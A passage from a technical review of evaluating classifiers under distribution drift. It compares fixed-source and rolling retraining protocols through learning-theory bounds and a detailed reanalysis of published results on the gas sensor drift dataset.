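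They also worked out how much weight to give source data when some labelled target data are available. Past a certain number of target examples, the best weight for the source data is zero, no matter how many source examples there are. That number was about 3,130 for a classifier with 1,600 inputs and a distance between source and target similar to that between their product types. Applied to batches, the result supports discarding old data, as the rolling protocol does, once the newest batch is large enough.

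### A bound for retraining

The theory of retraining usually treats data as a stream in which each example may come from a slightly different distribution. Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, limited how much the distribution could change between one example and the next. Call this limit Δ, and suppose that the learner uses the latest r examples and ignores the rest. Its error then exceeds that of the best classifier for the current distribution by at most something of the order of

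√(ν/r) + rΔ

Here ν is the VC dimension, a standard measure of the complexity of a class of classifiers. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds with the upper class always on the right, ν = 1, because no such threshold can put the lower of two points in the upper class and the higher one in the lower class. For linear classifiers with 1,600 inputs, ν = 1,601.

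The term √(ν/r) is the sampling error, which shrinks as the window grows. The term rΔ is the drift error. An example j steps old comes from a distribution at most jΔ from the current one, so the average distance over the window is at most about rΔ/2. This distance counts twice, giving rΔ, because old data can make the chosen classifier look too good and the best classifier look too bad.

To find the best window, set the derivative with respect to r to zero:

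½√ν × r^(−3/2) = Δ, so r = (ν/(4Δ²))^(1/3)

At this r, the sampling error is twice the drift error, and their sum is proportional to (νΔ)^(1/3). For example, if ν = 1 and Δ = 0.0005, the best window has 100 examples, and the bound is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. If the drift were eight times slower, the window would be four times as long and the bound would be half as large. At the original drift speed, a laboratory that received 20 examples a month would want to keep about five months of data, while one that received 100 a month would need only the last batch. These figures leave out the constants in the theorems, so they illustrate proportions rather than actual window lengths.

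*New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) derives the result with its constants and a more useful measure of drift, the discrepancy, which is the largest change in error for any classifier in the class. The distances used in earlier work also count changes in the distribution that don't affect any classifier's error. When the moving threshold shifts by 0.2, the probability of some events changes by as much as 8 points, but no threshold's error changes by more than about 3.5 points.

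The cube root appears because the labels are noisy. In *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, Helmbold and Long (1994) studied labels without noise, where at any time some classifier in the class makes no errors. A learner that uses only recent examples can then keep its error near √(νΔ), apart from a logarithmic factor. If νΔ is one in a million, the square root is 0.1% and the cube root is 1%. This fits the noise-free example of the ageing gas sensor, where one batch was enough. For noisy labels, Barve and Long proved in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* that the cube root cannot be improved in the worst case.

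### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

The formula for the best window contains Δ, which nobody knows in practice. Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, had a method that adapts to unknown drift, but only for labels without noise. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, solved the general problem. Their algorithm doesn't try to estimate the drift. It checks whether a longer window would do any harm:

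1. Start with a window of r = 1, the latest example.
2. Compare the latest r examples with the latest 2r. Find the largest difference in error between the two sets for any classifier in the class.
3. If sampling error could explain this difference, double r and go back to step 2.
4. If the difference is too large for that, stop and train on the latest r examples. Stop also when there are no more data.

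For many classes of classifiers, Step 2 takes only one round of training. The program takes the latest 2r examples, reverses the labels of the newer half and looks for the classifier with the fewest errors. A classifier that does well on these altered data matches the original labels in the older half but not in the newer half, which is evidence of drift.

The algorithm can stop too early or too late, but not by enough to matter much. While it keeps doubling, its upper bound on the error does not get worse. When it stops, the distribution must have changed within the last 2r examples by more than the sampling error, so drift would have added error to a much longer window anyway. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the algorithm's bound is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window, apart from a term that grows extremely slowly with the window length.

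The adaptive method also has an advantage when drift doesn't accumulate. In one example, the labels in two tiny intervals keep flipping back and forth. The distribution changes by Δ at every step, so the path length keeps growing, but the magnitude of the drift, measured from the present distribution, never exceeds Δ. An algorithm given only the step size would have to allow for changes that accumulate, so it would use a short window, with an error bound of the order of Δ^(1/3). The adaptive algorithm detects that old examples still fit and keeps them all, so with enough data its bound falls to about Δ.

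For many classes of classifiers, finding the one with the fewest errors is very hard, so the algorithm has to use an approximation. Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, obtain similar guarantees with a single round of training, whereas Mazzetto and Upfal need a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) applies a related idea to financial losses and looks for the longest recent window with at most negligible change.

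The best window also depends on the learning method, through ν. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides forecast error into the parts caused by too simple a model, too few data, and out-of-date data. A more complex model reduces the first part but needs a longer window, which increases the third, so the paper chooses the model and the window together. On daily returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016, the joint choice explained 14% more of the variation than the best fixed window. In the recession of 1990, the medium and long windows did worse than a constant forecast of zero, and even the shortest window explained only 0.9% of the variation, against 2.7% for the joint choice.

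Batch size alone can therefore reverse a ranking between the two protocols. In an invented example, suppose that a complex method would reach 85% with unlimited data but loses 60/n points to sampling error, while a simple one would reach 84% and loses 6/n. Drift affects both methods equally, so the scores below leave it out. If batch 1 has n = 100 and the later batches have n = 10, the complex method wins under the fixed-source protocol, 84.4% to 83.9%. Under the rolling protocol, it loses 79.0% to 83.4% once the small batches are in use.

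### What upper bounds cannot tell

The protocol with the smaller bound can still have the lower score, because each bound is only an upper limit. The bounds also limit different quantities. The one by Ben-David and colleagues limits the fixed classifier's target error, while the retraining bound limits the excess error over the best classifier in the class. If a new batch is so noisy that the best classifier reaches only 60% accuracy, the rolling score will be poor even if the excess is close to zero.

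Barve and Long's proof that the bound is tight means that some sequence of distributions is as bad as the cube root suggests, but the loss in a given laboratory may be much smaller, so the bound is not a forecast. The moving threshold is one such case. If its drift becomes eight times slower and the laboratory adjusts the window to match, the general bound falls by half, but the actual loss from drift and sampling falls to about a quarter, because accuracy changes so little near the best threshold. Mazzetto and Upfal likewise note that their allowance for sampling error assumes the worst distribution and can be loose for others. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) replaces it with an allowance calculated from the data, though for a different task, estimating how often each of a set of outcomes occurs.

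The score can also rise as the distance grows. Suppose that three batches later the threshold is off by 0.6, but the two class means have also moved apart, from 2 units to 3. The inputs have changed more than they would have through the drift alone, so a bound based on distance would lead us to expect a decline. But the old classifier's accuracy rises from 84.1% to 89.9% because the classes are easier to separate.

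## Both protocols on the same gas sensor data

Much of the research on drifting gas sensors since 2012 has used one dataset, and several groups have run both protocols on it. Vergara, Vembu and colleagues (2012) introduced the data in *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*, after exposing the same 16 sensors to six gases over three years. The 13,910 measurements are available from the UCI Machine Learning Repository as the *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012). On these data, a standard classifier averages 39% under the fixed-source protocol and 68% under the rolling protocol. Drift explains part of that gap. The rest comes from the batch sizes, a gas that is missing from some batches, and how researchers average the scores.

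### Ten unequal batches

Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta (2015) describe the procedure in *Chemical gas sensor array dataset*. For each measurement, a computer-controlled system passed dry air over the sensors for 50 seconds, then one of six gases for 100 seconds, then clean air for 200 seconds. The gas was ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone, ethylene, ethanol or toluene, at a concentration between 5 and 1,000 parts per million. Eight numbers summarise the response of each of the 16 sensors, so every example has 128 inputs, and the task is to identify the gas from them.

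The researchers grouped the 36 months into ten batches so that each would contain enough examples, but the batches still differ greatly in size:

| Batch | Months | Examples | Toluene examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 445 | 74 |
| 2 | 3–4, 8–10 | 1,244 | 5 |
| 3 | 11–13 | 1,586 | 0 |
| 4 | 14–15 | 161 | 0 |
| 5 | 16 | 197 | 0 |
| 6 | 17–20 | 2,300 | 467 |
| 7 | 21 | 3,613 | 568 |
| 8 | 22–23 | 294 | 18 |
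| 9 | 24, 30 | 470 | 101 |
| 10 | 36 | 3,600 | 600 |

The gaps in time are uneven too. Batch 8 began the month after batch 7, but batch 10 came six months after the end of batch 9, so a lag of one batch can involve very different amounts of ageing. The mix of gases also changed. The most common gas in batch 2 makes up 43% of that batch but only 16% of batch 1, and in batch 10 all six gases are equally common. This label shift comes from the laboratory's choice of experiments, not from the sensors.

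Published tables contain the same counts but assign some of them to different gases. For batch 1, Fonollosa and colleagues list 98 acetaldehyde examples and 30 ethylene examples. Dong and Han's *Real-Time Correction and Long-Term Drift Compensation in MOS Gas Sensor Arrays* (2025) reverses these two counts, and *Drift-Robust Lightweight Deep Learning on Open Gas Sensor Benchmarks* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) also gives 30 for acetaldehyde. Dong and Han's columns follow the order in which the UCI Machine Learning Repository numbers the gases in its files, so that numbering may not match the original table. Toluene is the gas that affects the comparison of protocols, and its counts are the same in every table.

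Each of the first nine batches is easy to classify when the training data come from the same batch. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists accuracies between 98.9% and 100% for a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Each batch was split at random into ten parts, and each part was used to test a classifier trained on the other nine. A low score on one of these batches therefore means that the training data were unsuitable.

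### Ten methods under both protocols

Vergara and colleagues tackled the drift with an ensemble, a weighted combination of support vector machines trained at different times. Liu, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Drift Compensation for Electronic Nose by Semi-Supervised Domain Adaption*, treated it as a mismatch between source and target. Zhang and Zhang credit them with two experimental settings, which are the fixed-source and rolling protocols, and report ten methods under both. These are the average accuracies over batches 2 to 10, in per cent:

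| Method | Fixed-source | Rolling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.94 | 68.01 | +29.07 |
| SVM-gfk | 63.76 | 68.56 | +4.80 |
| SVM-comgfk | 64.00 | 69.40 | +5.40 |
| ML-rbf | 53.57 | 48.17 | −5.40 |
| ML-comgfk | 67.28 | 79.62 | +12.34 |
| ELM | 57.93 | 63.36 | +5.43 |
| DAELM-S, 20 target labels | 80.84 | 84.53 | +3.69 |
| DAELM-S, 30 target labels | 87.00 | 88.64 | +1.64 |
| DAELM-T, 40 target labels | 85.62 | 85.10 | −0.52 |
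| DAELM-T, 50 target labels | 91.86 | 91.82 | −0.04 |

SVM is the plain support vector machine. SVM-gfk adds a geodesic flow kernel, a measure of similarity that accounts for how the inputs change from source to target, and SVM-comgfk uses a combination of such kernels. The two ML methods are semi-supervised and favour rules that treat similar inputs alike. ELM stands for extreme learning machine, a neural network with random connections into its one hidden layer, so that training sets only the output weights. Zhang and Zhang's own DAELM methods adapt an ELM using labelled examples from the target batch.

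The plain support vector machine (SVM) ranks last under the fixed-source protocol, 14.6 points behind ML-rbf. Under the rolling protocol, it is almost 20 points ahead of ML-rbf and has also overtaken ELM. The top seven methods stay in the same order, but the gaps between them change. SVM-gfk beats the plain SVM by 24.8 points when batch 1 is the source, but by only 0.6 when the previous batch is the source, since a method that corrects for drift has less to correct when the source is recent. A laboratory that keeps using its original training data could reasonably consider the kernel a major improvement, while one that retrains on each new batch could reasonably skip it.

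The fixed-source scores of the adapting methods need careful interpretation because these methods change the classifier. Dong and colleagues, who compare earlier drift methods by the data they learn from, list several that use a whole batch of unlabelled target examples. Such a method keeps batch 1 as its source but builds a new classifier for every target batch. Its score therefore applies to a laboratory that never labels new data but collects each batch of readings and adapts to it before classifying any of them. Only the plain SVM's score applies to the sealed gas alarm that runs unchanged for ten years.

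The SVM's fixed-source average seems reproducible. Dong and Han trained their own SVM on batch 1, after correcting suspected errors in the data, and its nine scores average 39.0%. *Wasserstein Distance Learns Domain Invariant Feature Representations for Drift Compensation of E-Nose* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2019) also reports results for a plain SVM under both protocols, but they match Zhang and Zhang's to two decimals on every batch, so they are probably copies rather than results from a second experiment.

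### Small source batches

The rolling protocol uses batches 1 to 9 as sources, with 10,310 labelled examples in all. The fixed-source protocol uses the same 445 examples nine times. The rolling classifiers therefore have both newer data and, on average, more data. The scores for individual batches show how much this matters:

| Test batch | Examples in rolling source | SVM, fixed-source | SVM, rolling | Ensemble |
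|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 445 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| 3 | 1,244 | 61.0 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| 4 | 1,586 | 50.9 | 90.1 | 92.5 |
| 5 | 161 | 18.3 | 56.4 | 94.0 |
| 6 | 197 | 28.3 | 42.5 | 69.0 |
| 7 | 2,300 | 28.8 | 83.5 | 69.5 |
| 8 | 3,613 | 20.1 | 91.8 | 91.0 |
| 9 | 294 | 34.3 | 63.0 | 77.0 |
| 10 | 470 | 34.5 | 22.6 | 65.0 |

This comparison excludes batch 2, where the protocols are identical. On the four batches where the rolling SVM trained on more than 1,000 examples (3, 4, 7 and 8), it averages 88.3% accuracy, 48 points above the fixed-source SVM. On the four where it trained on fewer than 500 (5, 6, 9 and 10), it averages 46.1%, 17 points above the fixed-source SVM. The rolling SVM always trains on the preceding batch, so the number of batches between training and testing cannot explain the difference in its accuracy. Training set size probably explains much of it, although two of the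 four low scores have additional causes.

The last column, which gives the scores of the ensemble by Vergara and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Zhang and Zhang include the ensemble in their rolling table although it combines classifiers from several past batches. It beats the rolling SVM by 14 to 42 points on batches 5, 6, 9 and 10. On the other batches it gains at most 2.4 points, and on batch 7 it loses 14. So older classifiers were useful here mainly when the latest batch was small.

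Batch 5 is the clearest example. The rolling SVM trains on batch 4, which has only 161 examples, and gets 56.4% right. Dong and Han trained an SVM on batches 1 and 2 together, and it got 87.3% right on batch 5. Their training data were at least six months out of date but included ten times as many examples. Their corrections to the data may account for some of the difference, but probably not much, since their SVM trained on batch 1 alone got only 23.9% on batch 5. The result fits the break-even rule, under which a larger old source can beat a small new one.

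A laboratory could separate the effects of age and size by drawing the same number of examples, such as 161, from every source batch, although the missing gas would remain a problem. Neither Zhang and Zhang nor Tao and colleagues sampled the batches this way.

### The gas that batch 5 lacks

Batches 3, 4 and 5 contain no toluene. This does no harm when a classifier trained on batch 3 is tested on batch 4, because there is no toluene to recognise. But 467 of the 2,300 examples in batch 6 are toluene, and a classifier that has seen only batch 5 has no such category. The best accuracy it can reach is

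(2,300 − 467) ÷ 2,300 = 1,833 ÷ 2,300 = 79.7%

The ceiling applies only to the rolling protocol, because the fixed protocol trains on batch 1, which has 74 toluene examples. It lowers the highest possible rolling average from 100% to 97.7%. In Zhang and Zhang's results, the only methods that exceed 79.7% on this pair of batches are the four DAELM versions, which had labelled examples from batch 6.

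How much the ceiling matters depends on the method. The rolling SVM classified 978 examples of batch 6 correctly, which is only 53.4% of the 1,833 it could have gotten right, so it would have done badly even if no gas had been missing. WDLFR, a neural network proposed by Tao and colleagues, learns features whose distributions are similar in source and target. On batch 6 it scores 94.5% with batch 1 as the source and 74.6% with batch 5. The missing gas accounts for nearly the whole drop, because 74.6% of 2,300 is about 1,715 examples, or 93.6% of the possible 1,833.

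One such batch can change which protocol has the higher average. Tao and colleagues also tested domain regularized component analysis (DRCA), which projects the data so that the source and target averages lie close together while each keeps its spread. DRCA scores 77.6% under the fixed-source protocol and 74.2% under the rolling one, so retraining appears to hurt, but without batch 6 the averages are 76.5% and 77.1%, slightly higher with retraining. WDLFR scores 82.6% under the fixed-source protocol. Tao and colleagues report a rolling average of 83.1%, but their nine scores average 82.7%, almost the same as the fixed-source figure.

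A researcher could deal with the missing gas by leaving toluene out of the test on batch 6, or by reporting the highest achievable score next to the actual one. Leaving toluene out measures how well the classifier recognises the gases it was trained on. Reporting both scores keeps the errors a real user would see, because a laboratory that threw away its toluene readings and retrained on batch 5 would misclassify all the toluene that followed.

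### Batch 10

The plain SVM gets 34.5% of batch 10 right when it trains on batch 1 and 22.6% when it trains on batch 9. Guessing would get 16.7%, because the six gases are equally common. Most other methods also do worse with the newer source. SVM-gfk falls from 41.8% to 15.8% and ML-rbf from 34.9% to 12.4%, which puts both below guessing. All four methods that Tao and colleagues ran themselves do worse too, including WDLFR, which drops from 62.6% to 46.4%. Only the DAELM versions with 30 or more target labels do slightly better with batch 9. Every method used the same two source batches, so the results don't independently confirm each other.

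Batch 1 has 445 examples and batch 9 has 470, so size is not the reason this time. Tao and colleagues point out that the sensors had been switched off for five months before batch 10 and had become irreversibly contaminated. The last step is therefore a sudden change, which explains why all the scores are low but not why the older source should be better. If contamination had pushed the readings further in the direction they were already moving, batch 9 would still have been closer to batch 10. Perhaps the months without power moved the readings partly back, or batch 9 is an unusual source because it combines two months half a year apart. A full accuracy table would help to decide between these explanations. If batches 6, 7 and 8 were also better sources for batch 10 than batch 9, the problem would lie with batch 9.

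Vergara and colleagues also used a faulty version of batch 10, because the UCI Machine Learning Repository did not correct the corrupted values in the file's last 120 lines until October 2013. Those lines are only 3.3% of the batch, too few to cause a difference of 12 points.

### Averaging over batches or over examples

Zhang and Zhang add up nine accuracies and divide by nine. An example from batch 4, which has 161, then counts 22 times as much as an example from batch 10, which has 3,600. The alternative is to count correct predictions over all 13,465 test examples. Multiplying each SVM accuracy by the size of its batch gives the following numbers of correct predictions for batches 2 to 10:

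fixed-source: 925 + 968 + 82 + 36 + 650 + 1,041 + 59 + 161 + 1,241 = 5,163

rolling: 925 + 1,393 + 145 + 111 + 978 + 3,018 + 270 + 296 + 815 = 7,951

That is 38.3% against 59.0%. The advantage of the rolling protocol shrinks from 29.1 points to 20.7.

Batches 8 and 10 account for much of the change. Retraining raises accuracy on batch 8 by 71.8 points (211 more correct predictions) and lowers it on batch 10 by 11.8 points (426 fewer). The gain on batch 8 is six times as large as the loss on batch 10 in the average over batches, but only half as large in the count of examples.

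Averaged by batch, SVM-gfk scores 4.8 points higher under the rolling protocol than under the fixed-source one. This advantage almost disappears when accuracy is averaged by example, at 59.1% for rolling and 58.9% for fixed-source. SVM-gfk still leads the plain SVM by 20.5 points under the fixed-source protocol, but the two methods are practically tied under the rolling one.

An average over batches estimates accuracy in a typical period, while an average over examples estimates accuracy on a typical reading. The average over examples would suit a factory whose sensor takes more readings in some months than in others. Here the batch sizes reflect an experimental schedule that no user would share, so it is best to report both averages and the score for each batch.

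Papers do not always average accuracy the same way. Dong and Han weight their "overall" accuracies by example. They propose IDAN, a neural network that learns features common to different batches and updates itself as new data arrive, and compare it with their earlier method, the inertial SVM. With batch 1 as the starting source, IDAN's overall accuracy is 71.3% and the inertial SVM's is 52.1%. Averaged over batches, the accuracies are 71.7% and 61.1%, so IDAN's lead falls from 19 points to less than 11. The gap is smaller because the inertial SVM classified only 8.3% of batch 10 correctly, and that large batch counts for less when all batches are weighted equally. Some of IDAN's lead may also come from updating rather than from the network's design, since it kept learning from each new batch in portions of 50 examples, while the baselines in this comparison were not updated after training.

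### Fifty labels from the target batch

With 50 labelled examples from each target batch, DAELM-T scores 91.86% under one protocol and 91.82% under the other. These scores depend on many target labels, so they are not enough to conclude that the method has solved the problem of drift. Nine target batches with 50 labels each make 450 labels, slightly more than the whole of batch 1, and in batch 4 the 50 labelled examples are 31% of the batch.

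The source should matter less once a method has labels from the target, and in DAELM-S this follows from the weights. DAELM-S minimises a weighted sum of squared errors, and Zhang and Zhang give each source example a weight of 0.01 and each labelled target example a weight of 10. Thirty target examples therefore have a total weight of 300, compared with about 36 for the largest source batch, which has 3,613 examples. It is not surprising, then, that the choice of source makes a difference of only 1.6 points.

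The near-agreement is harder to explain for DAELM-T. This method is trained to fit the labelled target examples and to match the outputs of a source-trained classifier on the unlabelled ones. The printed weights are 0.001 for the target labels and 100 for the match, which should make the source very important. Perhaps the two numbers were swapped in print.

The comparison also lacks a classifier trained on the 50 target examples alone. If that classifier scored about 90%, the data from either source would contribute little to the method's accuracy. Even a simple classifier might learn a lot from the 50 examples, because Zhang and Zhang's algorithm chooses them to cover the whole range of inputs. It starts with the two examples that lie farthest apart, then repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen. A user must therefore collect all the readings in a batch before deciding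 which ones to label.

### The first batch against all earlier batches

Recent work has moved away from training on only the previous batch. Lin and Zhan (2025), in *Sensor Drift Compensation in Electronic-Nose-Based Gas Recognition Using Knowledge Distillation*, compare the fixed-source protocol with the expanding-window protocol. They test a small neural network alone and with DRCA, knowledge distillation, or both. In knowledge distillation, a "teacher" network learns from the labelled source examples and assigns class probabilities to every source and target example. A "student" network then learns to reproduce these probabilities, so it trains on target inputs without seeing their labels.

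Lin and Zhan split each target batch at random into two halves, one for choosing settings and one for testing, and repeated this 30 times. On each of the nine target batches they compared every method with the baseline on four measures of performance, which makes 36 comparisons per protocol. The table gives the number of comparisons in which a method was significantly better, not significantly different, and significantly worse:

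| Method | Trained on batch 1 | Trained on all earlier batches |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge distillation | 15 / 20 / 1 | 9 / 24 / 3 |
| DRCA | 1 / 20 / 15 | 10 / 17 / 9 |
| Both | 1 / 20 / 15 | 11 / 18 / 7 |

DRCA hardly ever improves performance when batch 1 is the source, and often worsens it. With all earlier batches as the source, it helps about as often as it harms, and has one more significant gain than knowledge distillation. How effective DRCA appears also depends on the baseline. In the comparison by Tao and colleagues, its fixed-source average was 38.7 points higher than the plain SVM's, which suggests that the SVM was a weak baseline.

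A significant result in these tests shows only that a difference persists when the examples of one batch are reshuffled, because all 30 partitions divide the same batch and halves from different partitions overlap. Reshuffling does not add to the nine target batches, which all come from one sensor array, so the tests do not show that the difference would recur in another month or with another set of sensors. The four measures are also computed from the same predictions, so the 36 comparisons contain much less information than 36 separate experiments would.

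The tuning is a more serious problem. In their journal version (2026), Lin and Zhan explain that they chose the settings for each target batch by average accuracy on the labeled validation halves of all 30 partitions, which a laboratory without target labels could not do. Each example had an even chance of landing in the validation half of each partition, so the chance that it never did is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. They therefore used practically every test example to choose the settings they tested it with. The advantage may be small, since there were nine candidate settings for knowledge distillation and fourteen for DRCA, but the baseline had no comparable tuning on the target.

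### Is one previous batch unrealistic?

Lin and Zhan criticise earlier tests of DRCA for training on a single previous batch. They argue that people who build classifiers normally train on all the data they have. They add that this more realistic task is likely to be harder, because a pool of old batches mixes several distributions.

On these data the second claim looks wrong. Batch 5 has no toluene examples, but batches 1 to 5 together have 79, so pooling them removes the 79.7% ceiling for the test on batch 6. For the test on batch 5, pooling provides 3,436 training examples instead of 161. The ensemble, which also draws on several past batches, averages 80.0%, compared with 68.0% for the rolling SVM. Kim and colleagues trained a very small neural network on all earlier batches and report an average of 89.0%, and 77% on batch 10, without any special correction for drift. However, they subtract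 each sensor's median within every batch, which itself removes some drift, so the comparison with the SVM is loose. Lin and Zhan did not run the single-batch version, so their results do not test the claim.

Their point about realism is stronger, but it depends on the laboratory. A laboratory that keeps its records would have little reason to discard everything except the last batch, especially when that batch has only 161 examples. Dong and Han take almost the opposite view, assuming that training data come from an initial laboratory session or manual calibration and that training on a long history of labelled batches is unrealistic. Each position reasonably describes some users. The rolling protocol would suit a third kind of user, who recalibrates regularly and has reason to distrust old readings, for example after replacing some of the sensors. It is also useful in research, because each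 score involves only two batches, which makes it easier to find out what went wrong.

### The same adaptation methods with more history

Kim and colleagues published the most recent comparison in June 2026. Their network averages 38.7% on the later batches with batch 1 as the source, and 89.0% with all earlier batches. This 50-point gap is much larger than the gap between the fixed-source and rolling SVMs, although the classifiers and data preparation differ.

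Kim and colleagues also tested two ways of adapting to each target batch, DRCA and knowledge distillation. In the fixed-source comparison, where both methods received labels for 20% of the batch, DRCA reached 49.5% and knowledge distillation 47.9%, which they call statistically equivalent. When the network trained on all earlier batches, knowledge distillation reached 97.3% and DRCA 90.9%, a difference they report as highly significant.

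Here too, the change of protocol may not be the only reason the result changed. For the fixed-source comparison, Kim and colleagues used five partitions of the data and a test that cannot produce a p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs, so no difference could have been significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The other comparison used 30 partitions. The DRCA score of 90.9% also appears under the paper's name for the version without target labels, so DRCA may have used none, while knowledge distillation used labels for 20% of the batch. If so, some of knowledge distillation's advantage comes from those labels. Target labels certainly mattered under the fixed-source protocol, where knowledge distillation without them scored 37.5%, slightly below the network with no adaptation.

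## What the accuracy curves reveal about drift

Laboratory records help explain some of the low scores on the gas data, because they show that batch 5 had no toluene and that the sensors were off before batch 10. Without such records, researchers often try to infer from the accuracy scores alone how the data changed. This is risky because very different changes can produce the same curve.

### Five changes and their curves

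Take the moving-threshold model again, in which two equally common classes have means 2 units apart and the best possible accuracy is 84.1%. Assume that every batch is large enough to locate its best threshold. Over seven batches, the data might change in any of these ways:

- Steady drift: the best threshold rises by 0.4 with every batch.
- Sudden jump: the threshold rises by 1.2 between batches 3 and 4 and otherwise stays put.
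- Seasonal cycle: the threshold rises by 0.4 a batch up to batch 4, then falls by 0.4 a batch and is back where it started in batch 7.
- One hard batch: the threshold never moves, but the class means in batch 4 are only 1 unit apart, so no threshold gets more than 69.1% of that batch right.
- Harmless movement: a second measurement, such as room temperature, rises with every batch but has no connection with the class. The points move parallel to the boundary between the classes and never cross it.

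The accuracies, in per cent, are:

| Change | Protocol | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Batch 5 | Batch 6 | Batch 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift | Fixed-source | 82.2 | 77.2 | 70.3 | 63.5 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
| Steady drift | Rolling | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Sudden jump | Fixed-source | 84.1 | 84.1 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 70.3 |
| Sudden jump | Rolling | 84.1 | 84.1 | 70.3 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
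| Seasonal cycle | Fixed-source | 82.2 | 77.2 | 70.3 | 77.2 | 82.2 | 84.1 |
| Seasonal cycle | Rolling | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| One hard batch | Fixed-source | 84.1 | 84.1 | 69.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| One hard batch | Rolling | 84.1 | 84.1 | 69.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Harmless movement | Both | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

Steady drift and the seasonal cycle produce the same flat rolling curve. Under steady drift, the data finish 2.4 units from where they began, which is more than the distance between the two classes. Under the seasonal cycle, they finish exactly where they began. A flat rolling curve is therefore compatible with a very large accumulated change or with none. The fixed-source curves differ only from batch 5 on, so after four batches nobody could know from either protocol that the old conditions were about to return.

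The rolling curve dips on batch 4 whether the threshold suddenly jumps or that batch is just hard. The fixed-source curve again helps distinguish the two, because it stays low after a lasting jump and recovers after a hard batch. It would also recover if the threshold jumped for only one batch, say during a heatwave, but then the rolling curve would be low on both batches 4 and 5, because the classifier tested on batch 5 would have been trained on the heatwave batch. A rolling score can also dip because the previous batch was too small or lacked a class, as happened with the gas data, and in that case the fixed-source curve may not dip at all.

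A fixed-source curve can fall even when the best rule stays the same. If the class means moved gradually from 2 units apart to 1, always around the same midpoint, accuracy would fall from 84.1% to 69.1%. Retraining would not help, because the original threshold would still be the best available.

Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, report a change of difficulty in the other direction. They trained models on single years of tweets to find the names of people, places and organisations, and measured the F1 score, which penalises both missed names and false finds. Models built on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, scored about 10 points higher on the 2019 test tweets than on the 2018 ones, whichever year from 2014 to 2017 the training tweets came from. This uniform gain suggests that the 2019 tweets were easier, but mainly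 for RoBERTa, since models built on an older set of word vectors gained only 1 to 3 points. The difficulty of a batch therefore depends partly on the learning method, so it should be measured with the same method as the classifier under test.

### Splitting the loss

The same-period accuracy A[t,t] is such a measure. Subtracting the fixed-source score from it gives the total loss from using batch 1's classifier instead of a current one, and this loss has two parts:

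A[t,t] − A[1,t] = (A[t,t] − A[t−1,t]) + (A[t−1,t] − A[1,t])

The first part is the loss from training on data that are one batch old. The second is the loss that retraining on the previous batch recovers. The equation always holds because A[t−1,t] cancels. It is useful because every score in it comes from the same test batch, so most of the effect of that batch's difficulty drops out. Some remains, since all classifiers are close to guessing on a very noisy batch and the differences between them shrink.

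These are the two parts for the invented four-batch laboratory, in percentage points:

| Test batch | Same-period | Rolling | Fixed-source | Total loss | One step of staleness | Recovered by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 85 | 81 | 74 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 94 | 88 | 65 | 29 | 6 | 23 |

The rolling score drops from 90% to 81% on batch 3 because that batch is harder, not because the distribution changed sharply. One step of staleness lowers accuracy by only 4 points there, less than on either of the other batches. The fixed-source score falls by 16 points between batches 2 and 3, of which 10 come from the harder batch and 6 from greater staleness. It then falls by another 9 points on batch 4, although that batch is 9 points easier than batch 3, so the loss from staleness must have grown by 18 points.

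The same subtraction works on real data. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-2 to predict whether a politician's tweet came from a Republican or a Democrat. A model trained on tweets from 2015 had an F1 score of 91.4 on that year's tweets and 48.4 on those from 2020, a drop of 43 points. But a model trained on 2020 tweets scored only 78.0 on tweets from the same year. By this method, 13.4 points of the drop came from a harder test year and 29.6 from old training data.

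Either part of the total loss can be negative. In the seasonal cycle, the total loss on batch 7 is zero, the sum of 1.9 points from one step of staleness and −1.9 points from retraining, so the lab would have done better to keep its original classifier. The same happens in the real gas data, where retraining the support vector machine on batch 9 lowers accuracy on batch 10 by about 12 points.

The first part is negative when the previous batch trains a better classifier than the test batch's own period does, usually because the previous batch is larger. In the moving-threshold model, suppose the threshold moves by 0.1 between two batches, and the older batch has 100 examples per class while the newer has ten. A classifier trained on the newer batch loses 0.6 points to sampling error, while one trained on the older batch loses only 0.2, including the effect of drift. The apparent loss from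 one step of staleness is then −0.4 points. It would be 0.1 if both batches had 100 examples per class. A[t,t] can therefore serve as a reference only if its classifier is trained on as many examples as the classifiers it is compared with. All of them should also be tested on the same examples, the ones held out from batch t.

### What a simple before-and-after comparison misses

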